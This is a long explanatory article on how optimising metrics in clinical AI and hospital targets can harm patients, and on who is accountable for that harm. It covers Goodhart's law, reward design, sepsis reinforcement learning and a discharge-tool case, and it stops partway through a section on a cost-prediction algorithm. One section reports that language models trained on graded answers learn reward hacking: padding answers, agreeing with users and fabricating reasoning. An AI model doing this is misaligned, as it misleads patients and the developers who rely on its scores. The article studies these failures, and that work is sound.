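# Metric optimisation in clinical AI and human accountability for medical decisions

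## What are a clinical metric, an optimising system and accountability?

Clinical AI is software that uses data about patients to predict how they will fare, recommend or choose their care, or help decide whether someone will pay for it. Its designers have to build it around something countable, such as days in hospital, deaths within a month or money spent. These measures often overlap heavily with what is good for the patient, but rarely completely. Metric optimisation means raising or lowering the chosen measure. The question of accountability is who has to answer for it when doing so harms somebody.

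Suppose a hospital installs a tool that reads every inpatient's records each morning and lists the patients who could go home. The hospital judges the tool by bed-days saved, a bed-day being one patient in one bed for one day. On a Tuesday the list includes an 81-year-old woman who is recovering from pneumonia. Her temperature and oxygen level have been normal since Monday. But she lives alone up two flights of stairs, gets breathless on the way to the bathroom, and has a daughter who cannot come until Thursday, and the tool reads none of this. She cannot leave without a doctor's signature. The ward doctor has fourteen other patients to see, and the emergency department has run out of beds. The hospital counts two bed-days saved if he signs, and a weekly report to his managers records it if he refuses.

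### The numbers in the case

A metric is a number people use to judge care, such as bed-days, length of stay, the readmission rate or cost. A target is a level of that number that somebody has told the hospital to reach, usually with a penalty or reward attached. Hamblin and Shuker (2020), in *Beyond Targets*, insist on distinguishing the two. They argue that a hospital cannot run an emergency department safely without measuring how long people spend in it, whereas a target is a constraint that someone outside imposes to promote an aim.

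The aim is generally different from the metric. The hospital ought to care about patient welfare, meaning how well the patient's life and health go by standards that include what she values. Nobody can read welfare directly from a record, so the hospital uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Bed-days saved is a proxy for timely recovery, and a decent one for many patients, since most people want to go home and hospitals are bad places to stay longer than necessary.

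A label is the quantity that a predictive model learns to predict. For the discharge tool, it might be whether earlier patients with similar records went home within 24 hours. That label records what doctors did, including on days when they were short of beds, rather than whether the patients were ready to go home. A reward function is the score that a system learning to choose actions tries to maximise. A designer might award one point for each bed-day saved and subtract five for each readmission within 30 days. Under that scoring, a fall at home loses no points unless it brings the woman back to the same hospital, and the five-point penalty is somebody's judgement of how bad a readmission is.

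An optimising system is anything that adjusts what it does to raise or lower a number. It can be software or a hospital whose managers watch a dashboard.

### Who sets the objective

Clinical AI systems differ in what they produce, and the difference affects who chooses the number.

A predictive system produces a risk score, such as a 70 per cent chance that a patient will be ready to leave hospital tomorrow. Its developer chooses the label, which is the outcome the system is trained to predict, often from whatever the records already contain. The hospital that buys the system decides what should happen at 70 per cent, and that decision can turn the forecast into pressure to free the patient's bed.

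Other systems recommend or take an action, such as discharging a patient or raising a dose. Their designers define the objective in a reward function or a set of rules, perhaps with advice from clinicians, and the hospital may adjust the settings to suit its priorities.

Insurers and public payers may use a third group of systems to screen requests for prior authorisation, the approval they require before paying for a treatment, or to estimate how many days of care a patient should need. The payer or its contractor sets the objective. The woman's doctor has no part in setting it, though he may have to dispute the result.

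So in one morning the same patient could receive a readiness score, a discharge recommendation and an insurer's estimate of her length of stay, each designed for a different objective. The doctor who must sign her discharge will usually not have set any of those objectives.

### A heart drug that improved the number

Proxies caused problems long before clinical AI. In the 1980s cardiologists knew that heart-attack survivors who had frequent extra beats from the lower chambers of the heart were at higher risk of sudden death. Certain drugs suppress those beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect that they would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did.

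The investigators recruited patients with six or more extra heartbeats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first tried the drugs on 2,309 people, using a portable heart monitor to see whether the extra beats went away. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, or 75 per cent, and only those patients entered the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to the active drug or a placebo.

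After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 per cent), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). This was roughly one extra death for every 22 people treated. Deaths from disordered heart rhythm and cardiac arrests that patients survived totalled 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The drugs were causing more of the events that doctors had prescribed them to prevent, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, as summarised in Journal Watch (1991). A follow-on trial of the third drug, moricizine, ended early in 1992, also because of excess deaths, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

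The count of extra beats was a good predictor of which patients were in danger, so doctors assumed that removing the beats would remove the danger. It did not, which made the count a bad target for treatment. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts this result for patients like those in the trial but argues that doctors have stretched it to people with other heart conditions, whom the trial never studied.

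### Waiting-time targets

Nobody in the heart trial was gaming a metric. Emergency departments add a difficulty, because the people who produce the metric there know others will judge them by it.

From 2001 the English National Health Service gave each hospital trust a public rating of zero to three stars, and the chief executive of a trust with no stars risked losing the job. One key target limited stays in the emergency department to four hours, for 90 per cent of patients from March 2003 and 98 per cent from January 2005. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of stays longer than four hours fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004, even though more people attended. *Implementing performance improvement in New Zealand emergency departments* reports that waits did not improve over the same years in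 Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no such target.

Some of the English improvement was less than it seemed. In a longer paper, *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood described how hospitals had met the targets. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry. Some cancelled operations or brought in extra staff while the government was measuring. A companion target required a bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission, and hospitals met it by moving trolleys into hallways and counting them as beds. For 2004/05, the official share of patients dealt with in four hours was 96 per cent, but in a survey of patients it was 77 per cent. People misremember how long they waited, but this seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

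The worst harm that Bevan and Hood described came from a different target, for first outpatient appointments. Eye clinics in Bristol met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. By one estimate, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

The best study of the four-hour rule suggests that the target helped patients. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) found that the rule shortened the time affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes and cut their mortality by 14 per cent. The policy covered every public hospital at once and nobody had systematic data on earlier waits, so an ordinary before-and-after comparison was impossible. Instead, the study used a large spike in departures right at four hours to estimate how long the same patients would have waited without the target.

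According to an earlier version of the paper (2019), the 14 per cent reduction was in deaths within 30 days; after a year the reduction was 3 per cent. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people. Many of the extra admissions seem to have been made to meet the time limit, since those patients then received hardly any inpatient care. The extra admissions still raised the government's inpatient payments to hospitals by about 5 per cent. By then hospitals had software that tracked each patient's wait and alerted doctors as the limit approached, for example by changing a colour on the screen.

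The estimate assumes that the patients whom staff hurried through were much like the others. The economists found little difference in the characteristics they had data on, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Deaths also fell more where waits fell more, and the fall did not track admissions, but the economists acknowledge in a summary for VoxEU that this part of their evidence is not causal. Still, the study gives good reason to think that one crude target both distorted medical decisions and saved lives.

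New Zealand had a similar experience under milder pressure. From 2009 its government asked that 95 per cent of patients leave the emergency department within six hours, and relied mainly on publishing the results. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2020) describes this policy and reports gaming in at least four district health boards. Staff recorded patients as having left while they were still in the department, or discharged them to short-stay units that existed only in name. Commenting on the findings, Hamblin and Shuker describe the usual pattern as real improvement first, with embellishment added later.

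Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart was concerned with how inferences about an economy fail when the rules change, and the familiar wording is a later paraphrase. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, thinks the social scientist Donald Campbell probably had the idea first, when he observed that people exploit the metrics others apply to them.

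### Patients who leave without being seen

American emergency departments report the share of patients who leave before a clinician evaluates them. This "left without being seen" rate began as a proxy for crowding and access to care. *When Metrics Replace Values* (Chhabra, 2026) describes how, once the rate was tied to public reporting and payment, departments put clinicians in waiting rooms and triage areas, where a brief evaluation makes a patient technically "seen". Most patients then go back to waiting. Some departments also moved quickly through patients with minor complaints, who are the most likely to leave, at the expense of sicker ones. Chhabra grants that gaming can include useful changes to how a department works. He would keep measurement, but asks that measures tied to payment have a planned review and be easy to retire.

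He also objects that the rate holds emergency departments to account for a problem they only partly control. Berlyand, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced Functional Bed Capacity Due to Inpatient Boarding*, studied 373,388 visits to three departments in one city. More patients left without being seen when emergency beds were occupied by admitted patients waiting for a place on a ward. That finding also explains much of the appeal of a discharge tool, because freeing a ward bed can shorten the emergency queue. The pressure on the doctor in the opening case therefore comes partly from other patients' real needs.

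The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, announced in November 2025 that it would drop the rate as a separate measure, starting with the 2028 reporting period. The replacement, which CMS staff explained in a January 2026 briefing, counts the share of visits in which at least one of four things happens: the patient waits more than an hour for a treatment space with some privacy, leaves without an evaluation, waits more than four hours for a ward after the decision to admit, or stays more than eight hours in all. A brief conversation in the waiting room would not meet the first standard, and the third depends on the wards as well as the emergency department. But the old rate remains one of the four components, and each component is still a proxy with a threshold that hospitals can manage towards. CMS gave duplicate reporting, not gaming, as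 its reason for removing the old measure.

### Four ways of being responsible

Suppose the doctor signs, and the woman goes home on Tuesday, falls on the stairs that night and breaks her hip. People will say the doctor is responsible, or the hospital, or the company that sold the software, and they may mean different things by "responsible".

They may mean moral responsibility, which someone has when it is fitting to praise or blame them. Blame seems fitting if the doctor knew about the stairs and signed anyway to keep his name out of the weekly report, but much less so if he asked about her home and someone gave him a wrong answer. Philosophers disagree about the exact conditions, but in most accounts responsibility depends partly on what a person knew and could control.

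Professional accountability means having to explain the decision to others and bear consequences for it. The doctor owes an explanation to the woman and her daughter, to colleagues who review the case, and possibly to the body that licenses him and can restrict his practice. He owes it even if he did nothing wrong, because his explanation helps them find out whether he did.

Institutional governance is how a hospital chooses a tool, tests it, monitors it in use and switches it off. Someone at the hospital chose bed-days as the discharge tool's score, and decided whether to follow up patients after they left and whether to report a doctor's refusals to managers. Outside bodies also have a role, which in the United States is split among several agencies. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies and the federal rules in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment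 and integration*. The Food and Drug Administration examines AI devices before they reach the market, a separate office certifies health-record software and requires disclosures about predictive tools, and CMS exerts influence through payment and conditions of participation. No single body follows a system from design to daily use, so a discharge tool could fall partly under several of these authorities without any of them being fully responsible for it. The main gaps listed in the review include unclear accountability and large differences between hospitals in their capacity to govern what they buy.

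Legal liability is the duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. In a negligence claim, a court would typically ask whether the woman's care fell below the legal standard and whether that failure caused her injury. In many legal systems an employer must pay for its employees' negligence, so the hospital could owe her money even if none of its managers was to blame.

In a single case, one of these can apply where another does not. Suppose the record wrongly stated that the daughter lived with her mother, the doctor relied on it, and nobody at the hospital had ever checked how often that entry was out of date. The doctor may be blameless and still have to explain himself. The failure of governance lies with those who put the tool into use without checking its data, and whether anyone owes compensation depends on what a court thinks a careful doctor or hospital would have verified. Each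 person involved may also have done something small and excusable, so that nobody meets the usual conditions for blame even though it seems that someone should answer for the broken hip. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

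## Why can pushing a metric harder make care worse?

The heart drugs did harm without anyone cheating, whereas some hospitals gamed their waiting-time targets. People describe both as examples of Goodhart's law, but the difference matters to anyone accountable for the harm, because a hospital can foresee some of these failures much more easily than others.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal once someone optimises the proxy: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Its examples come from outside medicine, but all four occur in hospitals, often together.

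### A lead that is partly luck

Suppose a hospital ranks its 20 wards by how well patients do after discharge. Each ward's measured result is M = W + e, where W is the ward's real contribution to patient welfare and e is error, such as a run of unusually robust patients. All three are differences from the hospital average. If W and e are independent and follow the same bell curve, the expected value of W for a ward with result M is M/2.

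The reason is symmetry. A high total could come from good care or from good luck. Since the two vary in the same way, nothing in the total points to one rather than the other, and on average each supplies half. A ward that scores 10 points above average is probably about 5 points better than average. The other 5 points are error. If the error had three times the variance of welfare, a lead of 10 would shrink to 2.5. (Equal variance is not quite enough to give M/2. The two terms must also be normal or at least share the same distribution.)

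This is the regressional route, the mildest of the four. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post in which Garrabrant first set out the routes, notes that if this is the only problem, the option with the highest score is still the best choice. It is just likely to be less good than its score suggests, and a second measure with independent errors can show by how much. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also treats this route as the easiest of the four to beat, using ordinary Bayesian correction. Calling it "Goodhart's law" is arguably a stretch, since nobody has changed their behaviour. But if a hospital pilots ten discharge tools and buys the one with the best results, that tool will usually do worse in use than it did in the pilot, so a hospital that skips the correction will usually be disappointed.

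The effect is mild only if the error is unrelated to welfare. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyse the case where the two are related and both follow bell curves. Let a be the variance of welfare, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is negative when error tends to be high where welfare is low. Among cases that score above some high threshold m, expected welfare is about (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times m. With a = b and c = 0, this is half of m, as before.

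They assume that welfare varies more than the error does, which keeps the multiplier positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so patients with higher scores are worse off on average. This could happen with a discharge tool if confused patients report few symptoms, because some of the sickest people on the ward would then have the healthiest-looking records.

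### Rare, enormous errors

Errors in hospital records are sometimes very large, because someone merges two patients' files or a program reads a missing result as normal. Errors that follow a bell curve are hardly ever that large. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve.

Suppose the discharge tool scores 10,000 patients for readiness, and one record in a hundred contains a large error that makes the patient look readier to leave than they are. If the hospital sends home the top half of the list, those 100 records have little effect on the group's overall readiness. If it sends home only the 50 highest scorers, most of them may be there because of a bad record. Those patients will be about as ready to leave as the average patient, so a stricter cutoff can select a group that is less ready than the top half.

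*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for a score that is the sum of true value and independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, so that extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, raising the threshold for selection eventually brings the expected true value back to what it would be without selection. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising with the threshold, so more optimisation remains useful.

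Selecting patients for discharge no better than chance can cause harm, because the selected patients will be, on average, only as ready as the average inpatient, who is not ready to go home.

Mathematical analysis also shows that over-optimising a metric can do harm in some cases. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. They find the strong form when the metric's errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, meaning that extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal. Among the top scores, higher scores then go with worse results.

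They also give rough limits for heavy-tailed errors. If a score has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent. For bell-curve errors, their corresponding rule would allow a score with a correlation of 0.99 to be used to pick out about one case in 50 billion. Even with a correlation that high, a hospital cannot tell from the correlation alone which kind of error its score has.

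Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation turns harmful. Their claim is about powerful general-purpose AI, and it seems too strong for a discharge tool, because a doctor can examine the patients it scores highest. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is more hopeful, proving that, under its assumptions, some imperfect proxy will improve on current performance if the optimiser is constrained enough. In a hospital, this favours selecting only modestly on the metric and having someone check the highest-scoring patients by hand.

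### Beyond the range of past experience

Suppose a ward cuts its average stay from nine days to seven by eliminating waits for paperwork and weekend scans. Patients are better off. The managers see that shorter stays go with better outcomes, so they keep shortening them. When they cut the average from four days to two, there are no unnecessary waits left to eliminate, so the ward shortens treatment and observation instead.

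Manheim and Garrabrant call this the extremal route. Short stays were linked to good outcomes within the range people had observed, but optimisation pushed stays outside that range. They describe two ways this can happen. A simple formula, such as a straight line fitted to stays of five to nine days, may match the observed cases well even though the true relationship curves outside that range. Or a different process may take over beyond some point. For example, a patient who leaves on day 2 may go home before a complication has had time to appear.

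More data from the usual range will not reveal either problem. Garrabrant suggests choosing an option that scores well, but not so well that it is far from anything seen before. A hospital might aim for the shortest stays that a similar ward has already achieved safely, and ignore shorter stays that only a model predicts would be safe.

### Changing the number but not the patient

The heart drugs are a clear example of the causal route. Heart damage plausibly caused both the extra beats and the deaths, and suppressing the beats did not repair the damage.

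Early discharge can mislead people in the same way. Patients who leave on day 3 generally do better than those who leave on day 7, but sending a slow patient home on day 3 does not speed up her recovery. The day-3 patients do better because they recovered quickly, which is also why they could leave early.

Garrabrant offers a test for this route. The problem occurs when one acts to raise the proxy value, but not when one only selects cases where it is already high. So a hospital can use early discharge to find patients who recovered well, perhaps to learn what their care had in common, but it cannot make patients recover by discharging them early.

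He thought people usually avoided simple mistakes of this kind, and he could not think of a good example involving AI. It is fairly easy to construct one from medical records. Doctors give the most aggressive treatment to the sickest patients, so aggressive treatment is correlated with death in the records. A system that mistakes this correlation for causation will learn to withhold treatment from the people who need it most.

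### People who know the score

In the adversarial route, someone with goals of their own responds to the metric, as the hospitals that counted trolleys in hallways as beds did. Payment can have the same effect. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites the economist Leemore Dafny's 2005 finding that American hospitals responded to changes in Medicare's prices for diagnoses by recording different diagnoses rather than treating more patients.

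Manheim and Garrabrant include here what economists call the cobra effect. The name comes from a story, perhaps untrue, that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. Staff could game the discharge tool in a similar way. A manager could move the 81-year-old woman to a chair in a discharge lounge at noon, which would stop the count of bed-days while she was still in the building.

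Manheim has suggested several defences, such as keeping the details of a metric secret, varying it at random, combining several measures, or choosing the measure afterwards. He acknowledges that secrecy raises problems of fairness and transparency. These are serious in medicine, because doctors have a strong claim to know which metrics they will be held accountable for. Combining measures avoids this difficulty, but it gives staff more targets to meet and still leaves out whatever nobody measures.

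### Twenty deaths that the score leaves out

A system can also choose badly without noisy data or gaming if its designer left something important out of the score. In an invented example, a hospital can discharge a group of patients on day 5 or day 3. If it discharges them on day 5, 10 per cent are readmitted and 1 per cent die. If it discharges them on day 3, 14 per cent are readmitted and 3 per cent die. The reward function subtracts one point for each day in hospital and five for each readmission, but nothing for a death.

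| | Discharge on day 5 | Discharge on day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Points for days in hospital | −5.0 | −3.0 |
| Points for readmissions | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Score if deaths count for nothing | −5.5 | −3.7 |
| Score if a death costs 90 points | −6.4 | −6.4 |
| Score if a death costs 200 points | −7.5 | −9.7 |

A system that maximises the original score will send everyone home on day 3. For every 1,000 patients, that frees 2,000 bed-days but leads to 40 more readmissions and 20 more deaths. The score includes no penalty for deaths, and a patient who dies at home on day 4 can no longer be readmitted, so her death may even spare the hospital the five-point penalty for a readmission.

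If the score deducts D points for each death, day 5 scores −5.5 − 0.01D and day 3 scores −3.7 − 0.03D. The two are equal when D is 90, and day 5 has the higher score when D is above 90. A point is one bed-day, so 90 points is one hospital bed for about three months. Hardly anyone would value a life that low, but a designer who leaves deaths out of the score values them at zero, probably without having been asked how much a death should count.

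The hospital could also reverse the ranking by raising the readmission penalty above 50 points. The new ranking would be correct here only because deaths and readmissions rose together, so this fix would fail for any group of patients in which they did not.

Developers can apply the weight given to a death during a model's training or afterwards. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares training a model on weighted errors with training it to give accurate probabilities and then applying the weights. He finds that the second approach is at least as good under certain conditions, because weighted training can blur distinctions that a later user needs.

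Suppose a hospital counts an unnecessary stay as a loss of two bed-days, and sending home a patient who then dies for lack of hospital care as a loss of 90. It should keep any patient whose risk of such a death is above 2/(2 + 90), or about 2.2 per cent. If it later decides to count the death as a loss of 900, the cut-off falls to about 0.2 per cent, and the hospital doesn't need to retrain the model.

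This assumes that people apply the cut-off correctly. Gans shows that building the weights into the model can be better when people find probabilities too demanding to use, as a doctor with fourteen other patients to see may well do. Still, keeping the weights separate helps accountability because somebody has to write the number down.

### Effort follows pay

A score that leaves something out also affects how people spend their time. In their economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed how to pay employees who have several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Tying pay strongly to the measured tasks draws effort away from the others.

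Suppose the ward doctor has a free hour, which he can spend completing discharge forms or phoning patients' families. The hospital counts the forms but not the calls. Without a bonus, he divides the hour as he thinks best. If the hospital starts paying him for each completed form, only extra time on forms earns him more money, so he makes fewer calls. The hospital could restore the balance by paying him the same for extra time on either task, but it cannot reward the calls because it has no way to measure them.

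When the tasks compete closely enough for the same time, it may be best to pay no bonus, even though the forms are easy to count. A hospital could also give the forms to one person and the phone calls to another. Holmström and Milgrom's result therefore supports weaker incentives or differently designed jobs, and a hospital can accept it and keep measuring. The result also doesn't imply that strong incentives always do net harm. The four-hour target, for example, probably saved lives, because long waits were themselves dangerous.

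Something similar seems to hold for software, even though a program's time isn't limited in the way a doctor's is. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a score that omits some aspects of quality must under-invest in those aspects.

### A simulated hospital

Wang, Xu and colleagues built a program called Medi-Sim to study how such pressures move around a hospital. A simulated administrator sets the rules, including how much profit and health count towards the care teams' rewards, how large the bonus pool is, and how often auditors check the billing. The teams then use fixed formulas that respond to these incentives to decide how to code patients for billing, whom to accept or delay, how much effort to give and how to use scarce resources. Bonuses depend on a performance score that adds patients' health gains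 and subtracts waiting, rejected patients and cost. The program also records true health separately, so the researchers could compare it with the score. Most results are averages over 30 runs.

When profit dominated, the teams exaggerated how ill their patients were to bill more, and they turned complex cases away. A more even balance between profit and quality reduced both problems and improved the visible measures. But the teams then postponed care for complex patients, whose delay figure was 0.290, compared with 0.010 for simple ones.

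The researchers next varied the bonus pool under this balanced setting. The correlation between the performance score and true health was −0.447 with no pool and −0.839 with the largest pool. The score was negatively correlated with health even without bonuses because complex care could improve health while adding to cost. The experiment therefore shows larger bonuses making a bad measure worse, but it does not show how a good measure would have fared.

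More frequent audits reduced the exaggerated billing, but the teams responded by more than doubling their selection of easier patients. A real hospital that monitored only billing accuracy would have recorded this as a success.

In the last experiment, a language model repeatedly edited the hospital's rules, and a search program kept the versions that scored best. When the goal was profit, exaggerated billing rose from 0.758 to 0.807 and funds grew by less than 1 per cent. When the goal combined money and reputation and penalised unsafe or distorted care, the best rules eliminated exaggerated billing. Compared with the profit-seeking rules, they also halved rejections and kept about three-quarters of the funds.

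The search was only partly responsible for this. One of the rule sets the researchers supplied at the start already had no exaggerated billing. The search reduced that rule set's rejections from 0.058 to 0.033 and slightly lengthened its waits. When the researchers started with only neutral rules, the search found nothing similar.

The patients in Medi-Sim are synthetic, and nobody has calibrated the program to a real hospital. The researchers also chose the teams' formulas to match predictions from health economics, so the familiar distortions that appeared are unsurprising. They say the simulation cannot establish what would work in practice. It is more useful for suggesting what a hospital should watch when it tightens one rule than for estimating how large any effect would be.

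### Learning to treat sepsis from old records

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. In intensive care, doctors support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. They adjust both many times and disagree about how much of each to give. Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose a sequence of actions that earns the highest total reward, so sepsis treatment seemed well suited to it.

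The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. They trained it on the records of about 17,000 intensive-care admissions and tested it on a second, larger American database. For each four-hour step of a patient's stay, the system used measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results to assign the patient to one of 750 states, and chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. The main reward was for survival to 90 days, with an equal penalty for death.

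The AI Clinician learned from what these patients' doctors had done, and did not treat any of the patients itself. The researchers estimated how the patients would have fared under its choices. They reported that its policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' own, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses had matched its recommendations.

Survival is a much better reward than bed-days, though it gives the same credit for a patient who goes home well and one who never leaves a nursing home. It also comes only once, long after most of the decisions, so designers can add short-term rewards to help the system learn. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, mentions scores of how ill the patient is at each stage. But this brings back a proxy, because a drug that raises blood pressure will improve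 a score based on blood pressure whether or not it helps the patient survive.

Critics have focused on the evaluation. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) points out, for example, that the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons that the record only partly captures. Patients whose doses matched the system's recommendations may have done better because they were less ill to begin with, which is another instance of the causal route.

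Another problem is that few past patients received anything like the treatment under test. Researchers can estimate a new policy's value by giving more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would have. Suppose doctors and the policy agree on half of all decisions, independently each time. Over three days of four-hour steps there are 18 decisions, so only one patient in 262,144 would have received the recommended treatment throughout. Researchers can also count partial agreement or use a model to fill in missing outcomes, but the estimate then depends more heavily on the method's assumptions. Zhao warns that agreement between several methods gives little reassurance if they share the same assumptions. He also notes that a learned policy may recommend rare actions where the data are thinnest, which is the extremal route.

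In 2019, Omer Gottesman and colleagues published guidelines in *Nature Medicine* that told readers of such studies to ask whether the system had access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many patients really support the estimate, and whether the system would behave sensibly with new patients. Perera and colleagues similarly ask whether an apparent improvement over past practice might only be a complicated imitation of flawed historical data.

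Later work has addressed some of this. In 2022 Paul Festor, Komorowski and others tested the AI Clinician against four kinds of hazardous decision that they had defined with clinical advice. It made fewer of three kinds than doctors had, and the difference in the fourth was not statistically significant. They then changed the reward to discourage such decisions and trained a new version.

In 2025 Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues reported in *JAMA* on a narrower question, when to add vasopressin as a second vasopressor. Treatment that matched their learned rule was associated with lower hospital mortality. A doctor can check such a narrow rule much more easily than a policy with 25 options at every step, but the comparison was again retrospective. Zhao's review still describes a field with many policies and little evidence from testing them on patients.

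### Testing the reward

Zhao advises making sensitivity to the reward definition one of the main analyses in any such study. He argues that if small changes in the weights lead to very different policies, the researchers have found a problem with their specification and should not declare one policy the best. The discharge example would fail this test, because a penalty of 80 points for a death leads to discharge on day 3 and a penalty of 100 leads to discharge on day 5. A report that gave only one of these results would hide the most important choice in the design.

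He also advises against representing a firm clinical exclusion only as a large penalty, because an optimiser can accept the penalty in exchange for gains elsewhere. Suppose the hospital sets the penalty for a death at 100 points. Day 5 then scores slightly better than day 3, at −6.5 against −6.7. During a winter surge, managers raise the penalty for a bed-day from 1 point to 1.25. Day 5 now scores −7.75 and day 3 scores −7.45, so the system switches to the plan with 20 more deaths per 1,000 patients, although nobody has decided that deaths matter less. A rule that forbade early discharge whenever it added more than half a percentage point to a patient's estimated risk of death would still have applied after the change.

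An absolute rule for patients already on the ward takes no account of those waiting in the emergency department, who can also die because no bed is available. Absolute rules seem best suited to forbidding actions that no benefit elsewhere could justify, such as giving a drug to someone with a known severe allergy to it when a safe alternative exists. For other decisions, somebody has to choose the trade-off and defend it. Rules about estimated risk also won't help if the estimates are wrong.

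### Language models trained on graded answers

Developers train language models in a related way, using a grade instead of survival. A person, another model or an automatic checker scores the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. For medical questions, the grader can use a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on medical questions this way.

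A rubric is another proxy. If it awards a point for each warning sign mentioned, training could produce a model that lists every possible warning sign to everyone with a headache. A frightened reader would then not know which ones to worry about. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar possibility for language models in general. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting the answers it scores highly would then yield longer answers that are no better.

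Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey ways language models exploit their grading in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, including padding their answers, agreeing with the user and fabricating reasoning. They think part of the cause is that a grader compresses many qualities into a single score. Very different answers can then receive the same score, and training favours whichever kind is easier to produce. Automatic checking does not remove the problem, because a checker that compares only the final diagnosis with an answer key gives full marks to a lucky guess with an invented justification.

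Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty does not guarantee good results if scoring errors are heavy-tailed. The two scoring models they tested looked light-tailed overall, which is somewhat reassuring. But their more favourable theorems require the errors to be independent of quality, and they doubt that this holds.

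Of the habits in the survey, agreeing with the user is probably the most dangerous in medicine. A man who has convinced himself that his chest pain is indigestion may rate the reassuring answer higher. But research on language models in general cannot show whether a particular medical model has learned to exploit its rubric, so its developer would have to test it, for example by asking doctors who have not seen the rubric to compare answers from early and late in training. If the rubric score keeps rising after the doctors have stopped preferring the newer answers, the model is getting better at satisfying the rubric without getting better at helping patients.

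## What happens when a model predicts the wrong quantity?

A predictive model can misdirect care even if it is accurate and nobody games it, because it predicts the outcome it was trained on, which may not be what its users think it predicts. Suppose the discharge tool was trained on when earlier patients went home, and few go home on Sundays because the hospital has no pharmacist that day. The tool will correctly give nearly everyone a low score on Sundays. A manager who reads the score as a measure of readiness for discharge will wrongly conclude that the patients got worse overnight.

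Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, distinguish the label a model is trained on from the target it is said to predict. They point out that a label may reflect who was tested rather than who was ill. A model trained on such a label can predict it accurately and pass the usual statistical tests of fairness, yet not predict the target.

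### Predicting cost to find the sick

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to decide who should get one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) cites industry estimates that tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year.

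The researchers studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Outsiders can rarely examine commercial software in detail, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it predicted, and records of patients' later outcomes. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, all of them insured primary-care patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. It asked primary-care doctors to consider whether their patients who scored above the 55th percentile would benefit.

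The label was the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. This seemed reasonable because sicker people usually cost more and one aim of the programme was to save money. The Society of Actuaries had also used cost prediction to judge the ten most widely used algorithms of this type.

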